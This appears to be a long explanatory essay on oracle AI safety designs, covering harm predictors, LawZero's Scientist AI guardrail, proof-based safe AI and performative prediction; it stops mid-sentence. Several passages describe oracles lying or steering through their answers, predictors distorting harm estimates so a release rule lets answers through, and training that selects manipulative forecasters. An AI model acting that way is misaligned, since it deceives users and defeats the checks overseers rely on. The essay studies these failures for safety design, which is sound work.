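# Separating the harm predictor from the answer generator in oracle AI

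## Why would an oracle need a separate judge of harm?

An oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions, leaving people to decide what to do with them. The idea appeals to researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than humans. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that such a system would have great power to direct the future while its goals might be flawed. Confining the system to answering questions removes most of its means of acting, yet they still found that the approach "presents considerable challenges". The system can still affect the world through its answers, because they change what people do.

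Some recent designs try to make that channel safer by having one component of the oracle write candidate answers and a separate component estimate the harm each answer would cause if people received it. The reason for separating them is clearest when the oracle makes no mistakes.

### A true answer that does damage

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a bank's payment software has a flaw that would let one customer move another customer's money, and the oracle finds one. The correct answer names the flaw and explains how it works. An engineer at the bank could use this answer to repair the software, but a thief could use the same answer to empty accounts. Greater accuracy makes the danger worse, because a vague or mistaken answer would be less useful to the thief. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes dangerous cyberattacks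 among the misuses open to a malicious user who extracts knowledge from an AI system despite its guardrails.

An oracle could ignore the consequences of its answers and base them only on the question and the facts, but it would then give the thief the instructions he asked for.

The oracle could instead work out what each possible answer would lead to and give the one with the best results. It would then be choosing sentences for their effect on readers, although the same approach would seem prudent in a human expert. Suppose its designers have told it to keep thefts as low as possible, and the bank's own engineer asks whether there is a flaw. If falsely answering "no" would lead to fewer thefts than the truth, perhaps because this bank's repair plans tend to leak, the oracle would lie. It would give an alarming answer if frightening the bank into closing its online service would lead to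 the fewest thefts. Its instruction doesn't require it to be honest or to let the bank decide whether to close the service.

The problem grows with ability, because a more capable oracle would be better at finding the sentence that produces the result. Bengio and colleagues also argue, drawing on earlier theoretical work, that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a use for self-preservation and power. For example, an oracle whose job was to reduce thefts would do it better if people trusted it more and consulted it more often, and it could pursue both through its answers.

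Having a human review every answer before release helps only up to a point. The reviewer has to recognise the danger, which is hard when the answer concerns something no human had noticed before. A persuasively worded answer can also sway the reviewer as easily as it can sway anyone else.

An oracle is dangerous in the bank case if it ignores the consequences of its answers, but if it considers them, it is steering, using its answers to influence the world. Before going further, we need a way to tell when a system is steering.

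### A test for outcome-seeking

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the optimal size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

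Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If somebody reverses the odds of where the cheese is, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change tries to go left, because its choice depends on what that choice would bring about.

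The mouse could meet the condition "has learned of the change" through many trials. But if somebody moves the cheese just once, after the mouse's habits have settled, the mouse will still go right, and we can't tell from this whether it was after cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate changes that a system can adapt to from changes that come after its way of acting is set.

A system is *outcome-seeking*, in the sense that matters for oracles, if it produces its outputs because of the results they will bring about, so that the outputs would change if their effects changed. A thermostat alone fails this test, because if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton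 and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts once training stops.

A weather model computes tomorrow's rain from today's pressure, temperature and wind. If people began reacting to rain forecasts in some new way, such as by staying at home or suing the forecaster, the model would still produce the same forecast, so it fails the test. The result could change here too if we consider a larger system. If a broadcaster kept whichever version of the model its viewers liked best, the model and the broadcaster together would be responding to the effects of forecasts, and that selection would shape later versions.

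The oracle that picks the least harmful answer passes the test as it stands. Suppose it withholds a full description of the flaw in the bank's software because the description would do damage. If the bank repairs the flaw and the oracle is told, it will give the description, even though the facts about how the old software worked are the same, because answering would no longer do damage.

Some designs rely on a *fixed* component, meaning one whose parameters do not change in response to what its outputs cause after deployment. Fixing a component removes one way it could adapt, but its origin still matters, because Kenton and colleagues regard the creation process as often part of the relevant notion of agency. A fixed component may also still respond to new information. Unlike a thermostat, a language model with frozen parameters can read a note about what its answers will now cause, and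 if its answers shift accordingly, it has shown the kind of adaptation the test is meant to detect.

### Tools, and the separation of proposing from judging

The hope that a powerful system might inform people without steering them predates the present designs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this idea in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on the forum Less Wrong. One of his objections, reprinted in the post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool.

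Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. He illustrated the difference between an agent and a tool with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human, including the action's probable results and which alternatives scored well. He thought it was a category error to say that the tool wants anything, and saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He also distinguished it from the oracles then under discussion, which he understood as goal-driven systems that humans either hold captive or build to "wish" to be helpful.

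In that argument, Karnofsky suspected, though without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves two separable steps: considering possible actions and scoring each one. If programmers can separate those steps, they can have the system show people the scored options without carrying any out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already argued in an essay that Karnofsky quotes that a question-answering system needs goals to decide how to think. In his view, the system has to plan how to acquire knowledge, and it needs powerful optimisation to pick good answers from an enormous space of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software optimises all the time in tool mode. In an early response in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute conceded that it had not yet addressed the tool argument in clear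 writing.

Karnofsky has the better of the narrow point. Searching hard for a route does not give a program any interest in whether the driver takes it. But his tool has a soft spot in its second step. "Summarise this for the user" sounds innocent in English, and somebody still has to say what makes one summary better than another. If the standard is the belief that the summary produces in the user's head, the program is back to choosing words for their effects. A commenter on the reprinted objection found another gap, in the scoring. A prediction of what an action leads to could mean what happens if humans carry the action out, or what happens if the program outputs it. The two can differ widely. A theft is nearly certain if somebody competent follows the instructions for exploiting the bank's flaw; how likely it is once the instructions are public depends on who reads them and how quickly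 the bank reacts. (Others in the same thread doubted that tools would stay tools for long, an argument about incentives more than about design.)

Eric Drexler, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the separation into a principle for organising whole systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts that an adviser optimised for results has reason to manipulate its client's decisions, since it gains by pushing the client towards whichever choice goes best. He denies that this holds for an adviser optimised for results *conditional on* what the client does. Such an adviser is rewarded for the accuracy of statements like "if you do this, that will probably follow", so it gains nothing from the client choosing one way or the other. An oracle of this kind could set out options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client.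 Drexler added that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argued against merging planning, decision, performance and auditing into one opaque process. A companion piece, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, recommends that the evaluating process favour proposals whose explanations survive scrutiny. Drexler specified that the scheme describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of the roles. This makes the scheme practical but limits what it can guarantee. Assigning writing and judging to separate roles does not show how the system in either role works, and if one of those systems is capable enough to do the hard part of the work, most of the original safety problem may remain in that system.

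### A writer, a judge and a rule

The current proposals apply this division to the oracle's dilemma. An *answer generator* writes candidate answers. A *harm predictor* estimates how likely a specified harm becomes if a given answer is released. An explicit *release rule* turns that estimate into a decision to release the answer, withhold it or replace it. LawZero, the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes its version in *The Scientist AI* as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

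Let *x* be the question, *a* a candidate answer and *H* a harm, for example that somebody steals from the bank's customers within a year. The harm predictor estimates P(*H* | *x*, *a* released), and the rule might release *a* only when the estimate is below a limit *t*, which the person who set it can defend in public or change. Suppose the generator produces a step-by-step account of the flaw, with an estimated probability of harm of 0.30, and a shorter reply that the code for transfers needs an urgent security review, with an estimate of 0.004. If *t* is 0.01, only the shorter reply is released.

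All this assumes that a system can predict consequences without choosing its outputs to bring them about. Bengio and colleagues base their design on that distinction. An honest predictor may forecast the effects of its own deployed outputs, and such forecasts are still statements about the world, not attempts to change it. The *Discovering Agents* test makes the idea precise, provided one varies the effects of the estimate itself. If the bank repairs its software, the harm estimate should fall because the answer has become less dangerous, which is ordinary forecasting. But the estimate should not change merely because its own effects do. If the engineers lower the limit so that an estimate of 0.03 now blocks an answer it used to let through, a predictor that only forecasts still gives 0.03. One that lowers the figure to get the answer released is seeking an outcome, however good its reasons.

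That is one place where outcome-seeking could return despite the division. LawZero calls the general danger *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. A predictor might acquire it because training rewarded its estimates for their effects, or for some unintended reason that its outputs do not reveal.

The generator isn't required to be neutral, and it probably has to do some searching and planning to produce inventive answers. If its training also favours answers that please readers or get past the judge, it may learn to write for those effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training present-day assistants to please amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of what they write.

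Even if neither the predictor nor the generator seeks outcomes, the combined system can. Suppose the bank repairs its flaw. The harm estimate falls, and the rule releases the step-by-step account that it withheld the day before. The system's output has changed because the effects of that output changed, so the system meets the test for outcome-seeking, and does so by design. A rule that can only withhold answers may steer the world very little. But if the generator writes ten thousand candidates and the rule releases the one with the lowest harm estimate, the system is once again an oracle that chooses its answer for the consequences.

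## How do the proposed designs divide the work?

Engineers can divide an oracle into a generator, a harm predictor and a release rule in several ways. They can give the generator and the harm predictor different weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. They can train the two on different signals, so that only the generator is rewarded for pleasing readers. Or they can use a single network for both jobs and keep only the release decision outside it. The choice matters because a network that predicts the harm of its own answers can't provide an independent check on them.

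### Theories first, then answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. In the long-term plan, the system has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain its observations, each with a probability. An *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate how likely a proposed answer to a question is to be true.

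To work out a theory's probability, the system multiplies how plausible the theory was beforehand (its *prior*) by how well it predicts the observations. It then scales the results for all the theories to add up to one, which gives the *Bayesian posterior*. The prior falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. If each extra bit halves it, a theory that is ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable, and must predict the observations that much better to end up equally probable.

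Suppose a bank's records show forty transfers that no customer ordered. Either a software flaw or stolen passwords could explain them, and the world model assigns these explanations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone asks whether new passwords would stop the transfers. If the probability that they would is, say, 0.05 under the software explanation and 0.9 under the password explanation, the inference machine returns 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305. A system that used only the more likely explanation would have returned 0.05, and the bank might have left stolen passwords in use.

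The inference machine estimates the probability of an event, whereas a language model learns from text how likely people are to write a given sentence. The two probabilities can differ widely for a sentence that people like to repeat. The inference machine also keeps no memory between queries, so its estimate depends only on the current question.

The world model and the inference machine are both meant to be accurate, so separating them does not prevent accurate answers that are dangerous. Protecting against those requires using the finished system as a guardrail that predicts the harm from actions another AI proposes. This separation is about as complete as possible, because the agent and the guardrail are different networks, and the agent may have been trained with rewards while the guardrail was trained only to explain data.

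Bengio and colleagues also wanted Scientist AI to guard against its own misuse. A user could ask it to help design a bioweapon, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each reply and feeding back what happened. They proposed having another instance of Scientist AI assess the question or the answer, and blocking the answer when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. The two instances may well run on identical weights, in which case the one that answers and the one that assesses harm differ only in the question each receives.

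They added the expensive condition that the judge must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Otherwise the AI could find a harmful action that the judge fails to recognise as harmful.

The first guard that Bengio and colleagues planned to build gives up some of this separation. Engineers would fine-tune (further train) an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses about what a user's request might lead to, and so to put bounds on the worst cases. Such a model has already learned to imitate people and, usually, to earn their approval. If the guarded agent descends from the same model, the two share much of what they learned, including any goals. They accepted that short-term steps like this offer weaker assurance, and they expected to remove the risk only by training a system from scratch.

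### Who said it, and is it true?

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues starts at an earlier stage, by requiring the designers to rewrite every source before training, a step they call *contextualization*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presents this as one of two choices the safety case depends on. The other is *consequence-invariance*, the rule that training never favours a predictor for the effects its answers would have.

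The rewritten record states a fact outright if the source reports a direct measurement, a proven theorem or the output of a program that someone ran. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record would be that the Society stated this on its page in 2025, which is true, and it would leave open whether the claim is correct. Even a greeting such as "Hello!" becomes usable, because the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false, although the greeting itself is neither.

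Whenever a record contains a claim, the training procedure must also include the claim itself as a hidden variable, with its own probability of being true. Otherwise the system would learn only to predict more records of who said what, which would be of little use. Take three records about the bank. A security researcher posts that the transfer code accepts negative amounts. A customer complains that her balance fell after a stranger "sent" her minus 500 euros. The software's maker announces that it is secure. If the code really does accept negative amounts, that one fact explains both the post and the complaint, and the company's commercial interest explains the denial. If it doesn't, the post and the complaint each need a separate explanation.

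The distinction also protects the harm estimate. People often talk about a risk for reasons that have little to do with its size, as when an official wants to prevent a panic. A predictor that learned to continue their sentences would reproduce those distortions in its estimates. In the 2026 design, the *scaffold*, the ordinary, inspectable code around the predictor, queries it about harm in the factual form, such as the probability that thefts will happen, regardless of what a spokesman would say about them.

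Contextualization is a sensible idea, but Bengio and colleagues give a list of requirements for it and no finished algorithm. They assume that with enough data, facts will explain the records better than talk alone does, and that the system will interpret a plainly stated sentence as people intend it. They suggest testing both assumptions by, for example, presenting the same claim as a fact and as a quotation, or in translation, and checking that the answers are consistent. I expect these tests to be hardest to pass for questions about human behaviour, because outside mathematics and the formal sciences most of the data would be communication acts and few records would be plain facts. Bengio and colleagues also rule out starting from an existing language model, because such models learned from text that had not been contextualized.

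### From records to a number

Training on these records produces the Predictor, *Q*. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the Bayesian posterior given the rewritten data. The data stay the same throughout a training run.

The Predictor can return its estimate directly or work through intermediate steps with the help of an *Explainer*, a trained generator that proposes statements bearing on the question. If the question is whether a flaw will lead to thefts, the Explainer might propose "exploiting the flaw requires an employee's login". *Q* then supplies the probability of that statement and the probability of thefts with and without it, and the system averages the results, much as the inference machine averaged over two theories. There are too many possible statements to cover, so the system samples a few sets and averages over those. Because *Q*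 assigns every statement's probability, the system doesn't treat a statement as true just because the Explainer proposed it. The system can also show the sampled statements to the user as an explanation of the estimate.

The oracle in the earlier bank example wrote an account of the flaw, but the Predictor returns only a number. Given a statement such as "the transfer code accepts negative amounts", it might return 0.97, which would still be enough information for a thief to exploit the flaw. If designers want prose, the scaffold can call another model, even an untrusted agent, and have the Predictor assess its text before anyone sees it. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies.

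### When does the scaffold withhold an answer?

The Predictor always outputs probabilities. Only the scaffold can output "noprediction", the symbol for *abstention*, and it does so by a fixed rule.

People first specify a harmful event *H*. For a candidate answer *q*, the scaffold obtains two estimates from the Predictor: the probability of *H* if the system releases *q*, and the probability of *H* if it abstains. The guardrail turns both into log-odds, subtracts the estimate for abstaining from the estimate for releasing, and compares the difference with a threshold α:

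Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, release *q*) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, abstain)

If Δ ≥ α, withhold *q*. Otherwise release it.

Here *c* is the context, which is typically that of the user's question and may include earlier queries, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An event with probability 0.2 has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. Because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, Δ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which release multiplies the odds of harm. A Δ of 0.69 means the odds roughly double.

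The formula treats both releasing an answer and abstaining as interventions, which means it sets the output directly and works out the consequences, rather than treating the output as evidence. If the Predictor instead conditioned on the scaffold having withheld an answer, its estimate of harm could rise even though withholding had made nobody less safe. This is because the withholding would be evidence that the answer was dangerous.

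If *H* is the theft from the earlier example, its probability might be 0.003 when the system abstains and 0.30 when it confirms the flaw with the figure 0.97. The log-odds would rise from −5.81 to −0.85, so Δ would be 4.96, which multiplies the odds of theft by about 142. For a vaguer statement, "the transfer code needs an urgent security review", the Predictor might return 0.99. Releasing that figure would raise the probability of theft only to 0.004. The log-odds would rise to −5.52, so Δ would be 0.29. If α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds the 0.97 and releases the 0.99.

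This rule can be more lenient or stricter than a plain limit on the probability of harm, such as the 0.01 limit in the earlier example. Suppose thieves already know about the flaw and the chance of theft is 0.40 whatever the oracle does. The plain limit would block every answer, including one that helps the engineer, but the guardrail allows answers that add little to the danger. The guardrail is stricter for rare disasters. If an answer raises the probability of a catastrophe from one in ten million to one in a million, the probability is still far below the plain limit, but Δ is 2.3, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

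A limit on the change in log-odds allows larger increases in probability in the middle of the range. With α at 0.5, an answer could raise the chance of theft from 0.40 to 0.52 and still pass the guardrail. A designer who cares about the number of thefts would need a lower α for harms that are already likely. Because the log-odds of zero are infinite, the paper replaces any probability below some small value ε with ε before taking logarithms. If ε were one in 100,000, the guardrail would not detect an increase from one in ten million to one in a million, since both would be treated as one in 100,000. For catastrophes, the choice of ε could matter as much as the choice of α.

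Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.4, each one passes, but together they could raise the chance of theft from 0.003 to about 0.14. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole run of answers, and they acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't by itself keep the system within that limit. They mention the option of dividing a total risk allowance among the answers released over a bounded period, but leave the details to future work. They also assume that silence is the cautious choice, although an engineer in the middle of an attack might be worse off without an answer. They leave the threshold for such cases to separate analysis.

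Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call *performative prediction*. A published probability of 0.9 that a bank's customers will empty their accounts might start a run, while a published 0.05 might keep them calm, so either figure could be right once published. Because the data don't determine which figure to publish, the paper also leaves this choice to the scaffold, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the figure with the lower predicted harm.

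### One predictor in two jobs

In the 2026 design, the *Q* in the guardrail formula is the same *Q* that produced the answer. One network, trained on one objective, estimates both the probability that the flaw exists and the probability that confirming it leads to theft. The design separates prediction from decision without a second network by putting the threshold and the power to withhold an answer in code that people can read and change.

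Using one predictor both to answer questions and to judge harm automatically meets the 2025 condition that a guard be at least as capable as the system it guards. Bengio and colleagues also require the training to give real weight to questions about harm, because the guardrail depends on the Predictor's answers to them.

The disadvantage is that the answer and the estimate of its harm can go wrong together. A Predictor with a poor grasp of payment fraud might confirm the flaw correctly and still miss what a thief could do with the confirmation. If the Predictor had acquired a goal, it could distort both numbers to serve it. A second network with different training might catch either problem, but a formula that takes all its inputs from *Q* can't. Bengio and colleagues respond with a safety theorem that bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The design's safety thus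 depends mainly on how the Predictor is trained, and much less on checking its answers.

When the Predictor screens text from an outside model, the design again has two networks. The outside model may have learned from rewards and may be a full agent. The paper acknowledges that the whole system could then be an agent even though the Predictor is not.

### Proofs in place of estimates

*Guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches that predates the 2026 pipeline, replaces the harm estimate with a proof. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then provides an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

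For the bank, the world model might cover the payment software, how quickly the bank makes repairs and who is likely to read a reply. The specification might allow a reply to add at most one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an unauthorised transfer. An AI writes a candidate reply, and the scaffold releases it only if the verifier can certify that the reply stays within that bound in the world model. The AI that writes the reply need not be trusted, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote the reply. In the terms used for the other designs, the world model and the specification together serve as the harm predictor, and the requirement for a certificate is the release rule.

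Here "world model" means a description that the proof takes as given, whereas in 2025 it meant a trained generator of competing theories, each with a probability. The proof can still concern probabilities, as in the bank's case, so its advantage over an estimate is that someone who distrusts the whole system can check the certificate step by step, which nobody can do with a number from a neural network. But if the model omits that the bank's help desk forwards its replies to a contractor, the certificate remains valid and the customers still lose their money. A serious doubt about the approach is whether anyone can write down an adequate model of how people react to an answer.

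The designs also handle uncertainty differently. A Predictor with little information about a danger can still return a middling probability for the guardrail to use. If a verifier can't find a proof, it issues no certificate, and the system withholds the reply even if it was harmless.

| | Scientist AI, 2025 | Scientist AI, 2026 | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the candidate | Another AI, or another instance of Scientist AI | The Predictor, or an outside model that the scaffold calls | Any AI, trusted or not |
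| Judge of harm | The inference machine, using the world model's theories | The Predictor | The world model and the safety specification |
| Release rule | Estimated probability of harm stays under a threshold | Increase in log-odds of harm over abstention stays under α | The verifier supplies a proof certificate |
| Separate weights? | Yes for another AI; perhaps not for another instance | No for the Predictor's own answers; yes for an outside model | Yes, and the judge need not be a neural network |
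| Separate training signal? | Yes in the long-term plan; less clearly for a guard made from a frontier model | No for the Predictor's own answers; an outside model has its own | The proof does not depend on how the generator learned |

### What exists so far

LawZero's July 2026 paper is a mathematical argument about a system that has not been built. Bengio and colleagues list open tasks including an algorithm for contextualization, an efficient way to approximate the posterior with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, and tests of whether the system understands statements as people mean them. They argue that the Predictor could in principle match the predictive power of ordinary language models, but say they have not verified this by experiment. As an intermediate step, they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. That could show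 whether the method improves honesty or reasoning, although the resulting model would break their rule against starting from an existing language model.

Their funders include ARIA, a British government research agency that also set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the approach based on world models and proofs.

In the July announcement, Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. That is a strong claim for a design without a working example. Elsewhere in the announcement, LawZero more carefully describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from its scope. The thief who questions the bank's oracle is a case of misuse, so even a Predictor that met every requirement would not be guaranteed to stop him. It would provide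 a guardrail only as good as its estimates. The argument also leaves out larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero says it is now researching.

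## Can training give a predictor a stake in what happens?

The Scientist AI design assumes that a predictor can forecast consequences without acquiring a stake in them. Even a predictor rewarded only for accuracy can acquire one when its forecast affects the event it describes and is scored after release.

### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their savings and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

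A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Both 0.05 and 0.99 meet this condition, but they don't score equally. *Log loss* penalises a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The expected penalties are:

Publish 0.05: 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.95 × 0.0513 ≈ 0.199

Publish 0.99: 0.99 × 0.0101 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056

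The forecast that ruins the bank gets less than a third of the other forecast's penalty, although it is no more honest. Publishing 0.99 makes the failure near-certain, and a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome, which most work on scoring rules assumes, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when forecasts can affect the outcome, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

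The best-scoring forecast may not even be self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. No forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. Since this is not above the threshold, the patient gets ordinary care and probably dies, for an expected log loss of 0.44. A slightly higher forecast would save most of these patients but raise the expected loss to 1.03.

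Better scoring rules help only in part. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with two outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed that some rules bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to self-consistency when there are two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence. They also proved this is impossible for more than two outcomes. Self-consistency alone would not protect the bank, because a forecast of 0.99 is self-consistent.

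Checking the oracle's record would not expose the problem either. If it publishes 0.99 for many such banks, about 99% of them fail, so its forecasts look excellent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that measures of how well predictions match outcomes do not account for the possibility that a predictor improves its performance by steering the outcomes.

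### When does training find the worse forecast?

Training may not produce steering even when steering would score better. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss on outcomes that it treats as given. If the oracle publishes 0.05, about 5% of such banks fail, and any step away from 0.05 increases the loss on those records. The calculation doesn't account for how publishing 0.99 would have changed the records. But if engineers run two copies, one publishing 0.05 and one publishing 0.99, and keep whichever has the lower loss, they will keep the second, whose forecasts cause banks to fail.

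*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this difference with small learning systems. In the first test, a system had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both minimized the expected squared error at the current step. But whenever the prediction for the first number exceeded 0.5, the second number had no variance at the next step, which made it trivial to predict. Raising the first prediction from zero to just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made the next step easier.

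Plain gradient descent almost never produced learners that gave up immediate accuracy to get easier data later. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, this often produced such learners, although the loss function was the same. Larger populations and more frequent copying each made them more common.

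In Krueger and colleagues' second test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raised the next round's reward by a full point. The agents were set to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Population-based training again often produced agents that cooperated.

Cooperation also appeared under Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and involves no selection among learners. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its move, so it mostly compared defecting after it had defected, for a reward of −0.5, with cooperating after it had cooperated, for a reward of 0. Cooperation looked better because it usually followed earlier cooperation. For oracles, this means that forbidding selection by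 results is not quite enough, because a system can also go wrong by learning from data in which its own habits are mixed up with their effects.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users came back. They ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience sooner. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that had passed 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner must be fairly competent before it can exploit this kind of influence over users.

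A remedy called *context swapping* rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it has made. It brought behavior in both small tests close to normal, though up to 20% cooperation remained in one setting. It did not work in the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues built these environments so that steering was possible, and the recommender was a one-layer network, so their results are weak evidence about how often a large language model would learn to steer. But they show that a developer can turn a harmless learner into one that steers by changing how learners are selected, without changing the score.

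### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that a forecast can't affect the outcome that determines its score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle* that works this way. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would manipulate its users into releasing it if that raised its reward.

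After the oracle writes its answer, a random event decides what happens next. Most of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, an *erasure* occurs: nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when its answer has no readers, so it does best by reporting what it expects to happen in that case.

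If depositors stay calm when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle reports 0.05 for the bank. In the intensive care example, a patient without a forecast would presumably get ordinary care, so the oracle reports a 90% risk. The doctors read this and give extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The forecast is then inaccurate, but it told the doctors that the patient needed extra care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks usually want self-defeating predictions. It also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the oracle uses for its calculations, so people can read every real answer.

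Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Each company had baseline earnings of between 0 and 25, which it earned if no forecast was published. If the oracle's forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle should predict 6, and publishing that forecast raises the company's earnings to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read.

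The scheme also restricts what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and after an erasure nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle could be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer.

A harm predictor has a more serious difficulty because it estimates what would happen if the system released a dangerous answer. To score that estimate after an erasure, someone would have to hide the estimate, release the answer anyway and see whether anyone robbed the bank's customers. This is tolerable for small harms, but for catastrophes it defeats the purpose of the predictor.

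### Making predictors compete

People can also ask for *conditional* predictions, one for each action they might take. A forecast of what will happen if doctors give extra care doesn't become true or false because it leads them to give that care. But the forecasts can influence which action the doctors choose, and the predictor gets a better score if they choose one whose results are easy to predict.

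The guardrail from the 2026 design compares two such predictions, one for releasing an answer and one for abstaining. Suppose the true probability of theft is 0.99 if the scaffold releases an answer and 0.40 if it abstains. If the Predictor outputs these probabilities, their log-odds differ by 5.0, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the scaffold abstains. If engineers scored the Predictor on what then happened, its expected log loss would be 0.673. Suppose instead that the Predictor outputs 0.99 for both cases. The difference is zero, so the scaffold releases the answer, and the expected loss falls to 0.056. The false prediction for abstaining doesn't increase the loss, because the scaffold didn't abstain and nobody can check it.

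Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. For two predictors, the first one's score is

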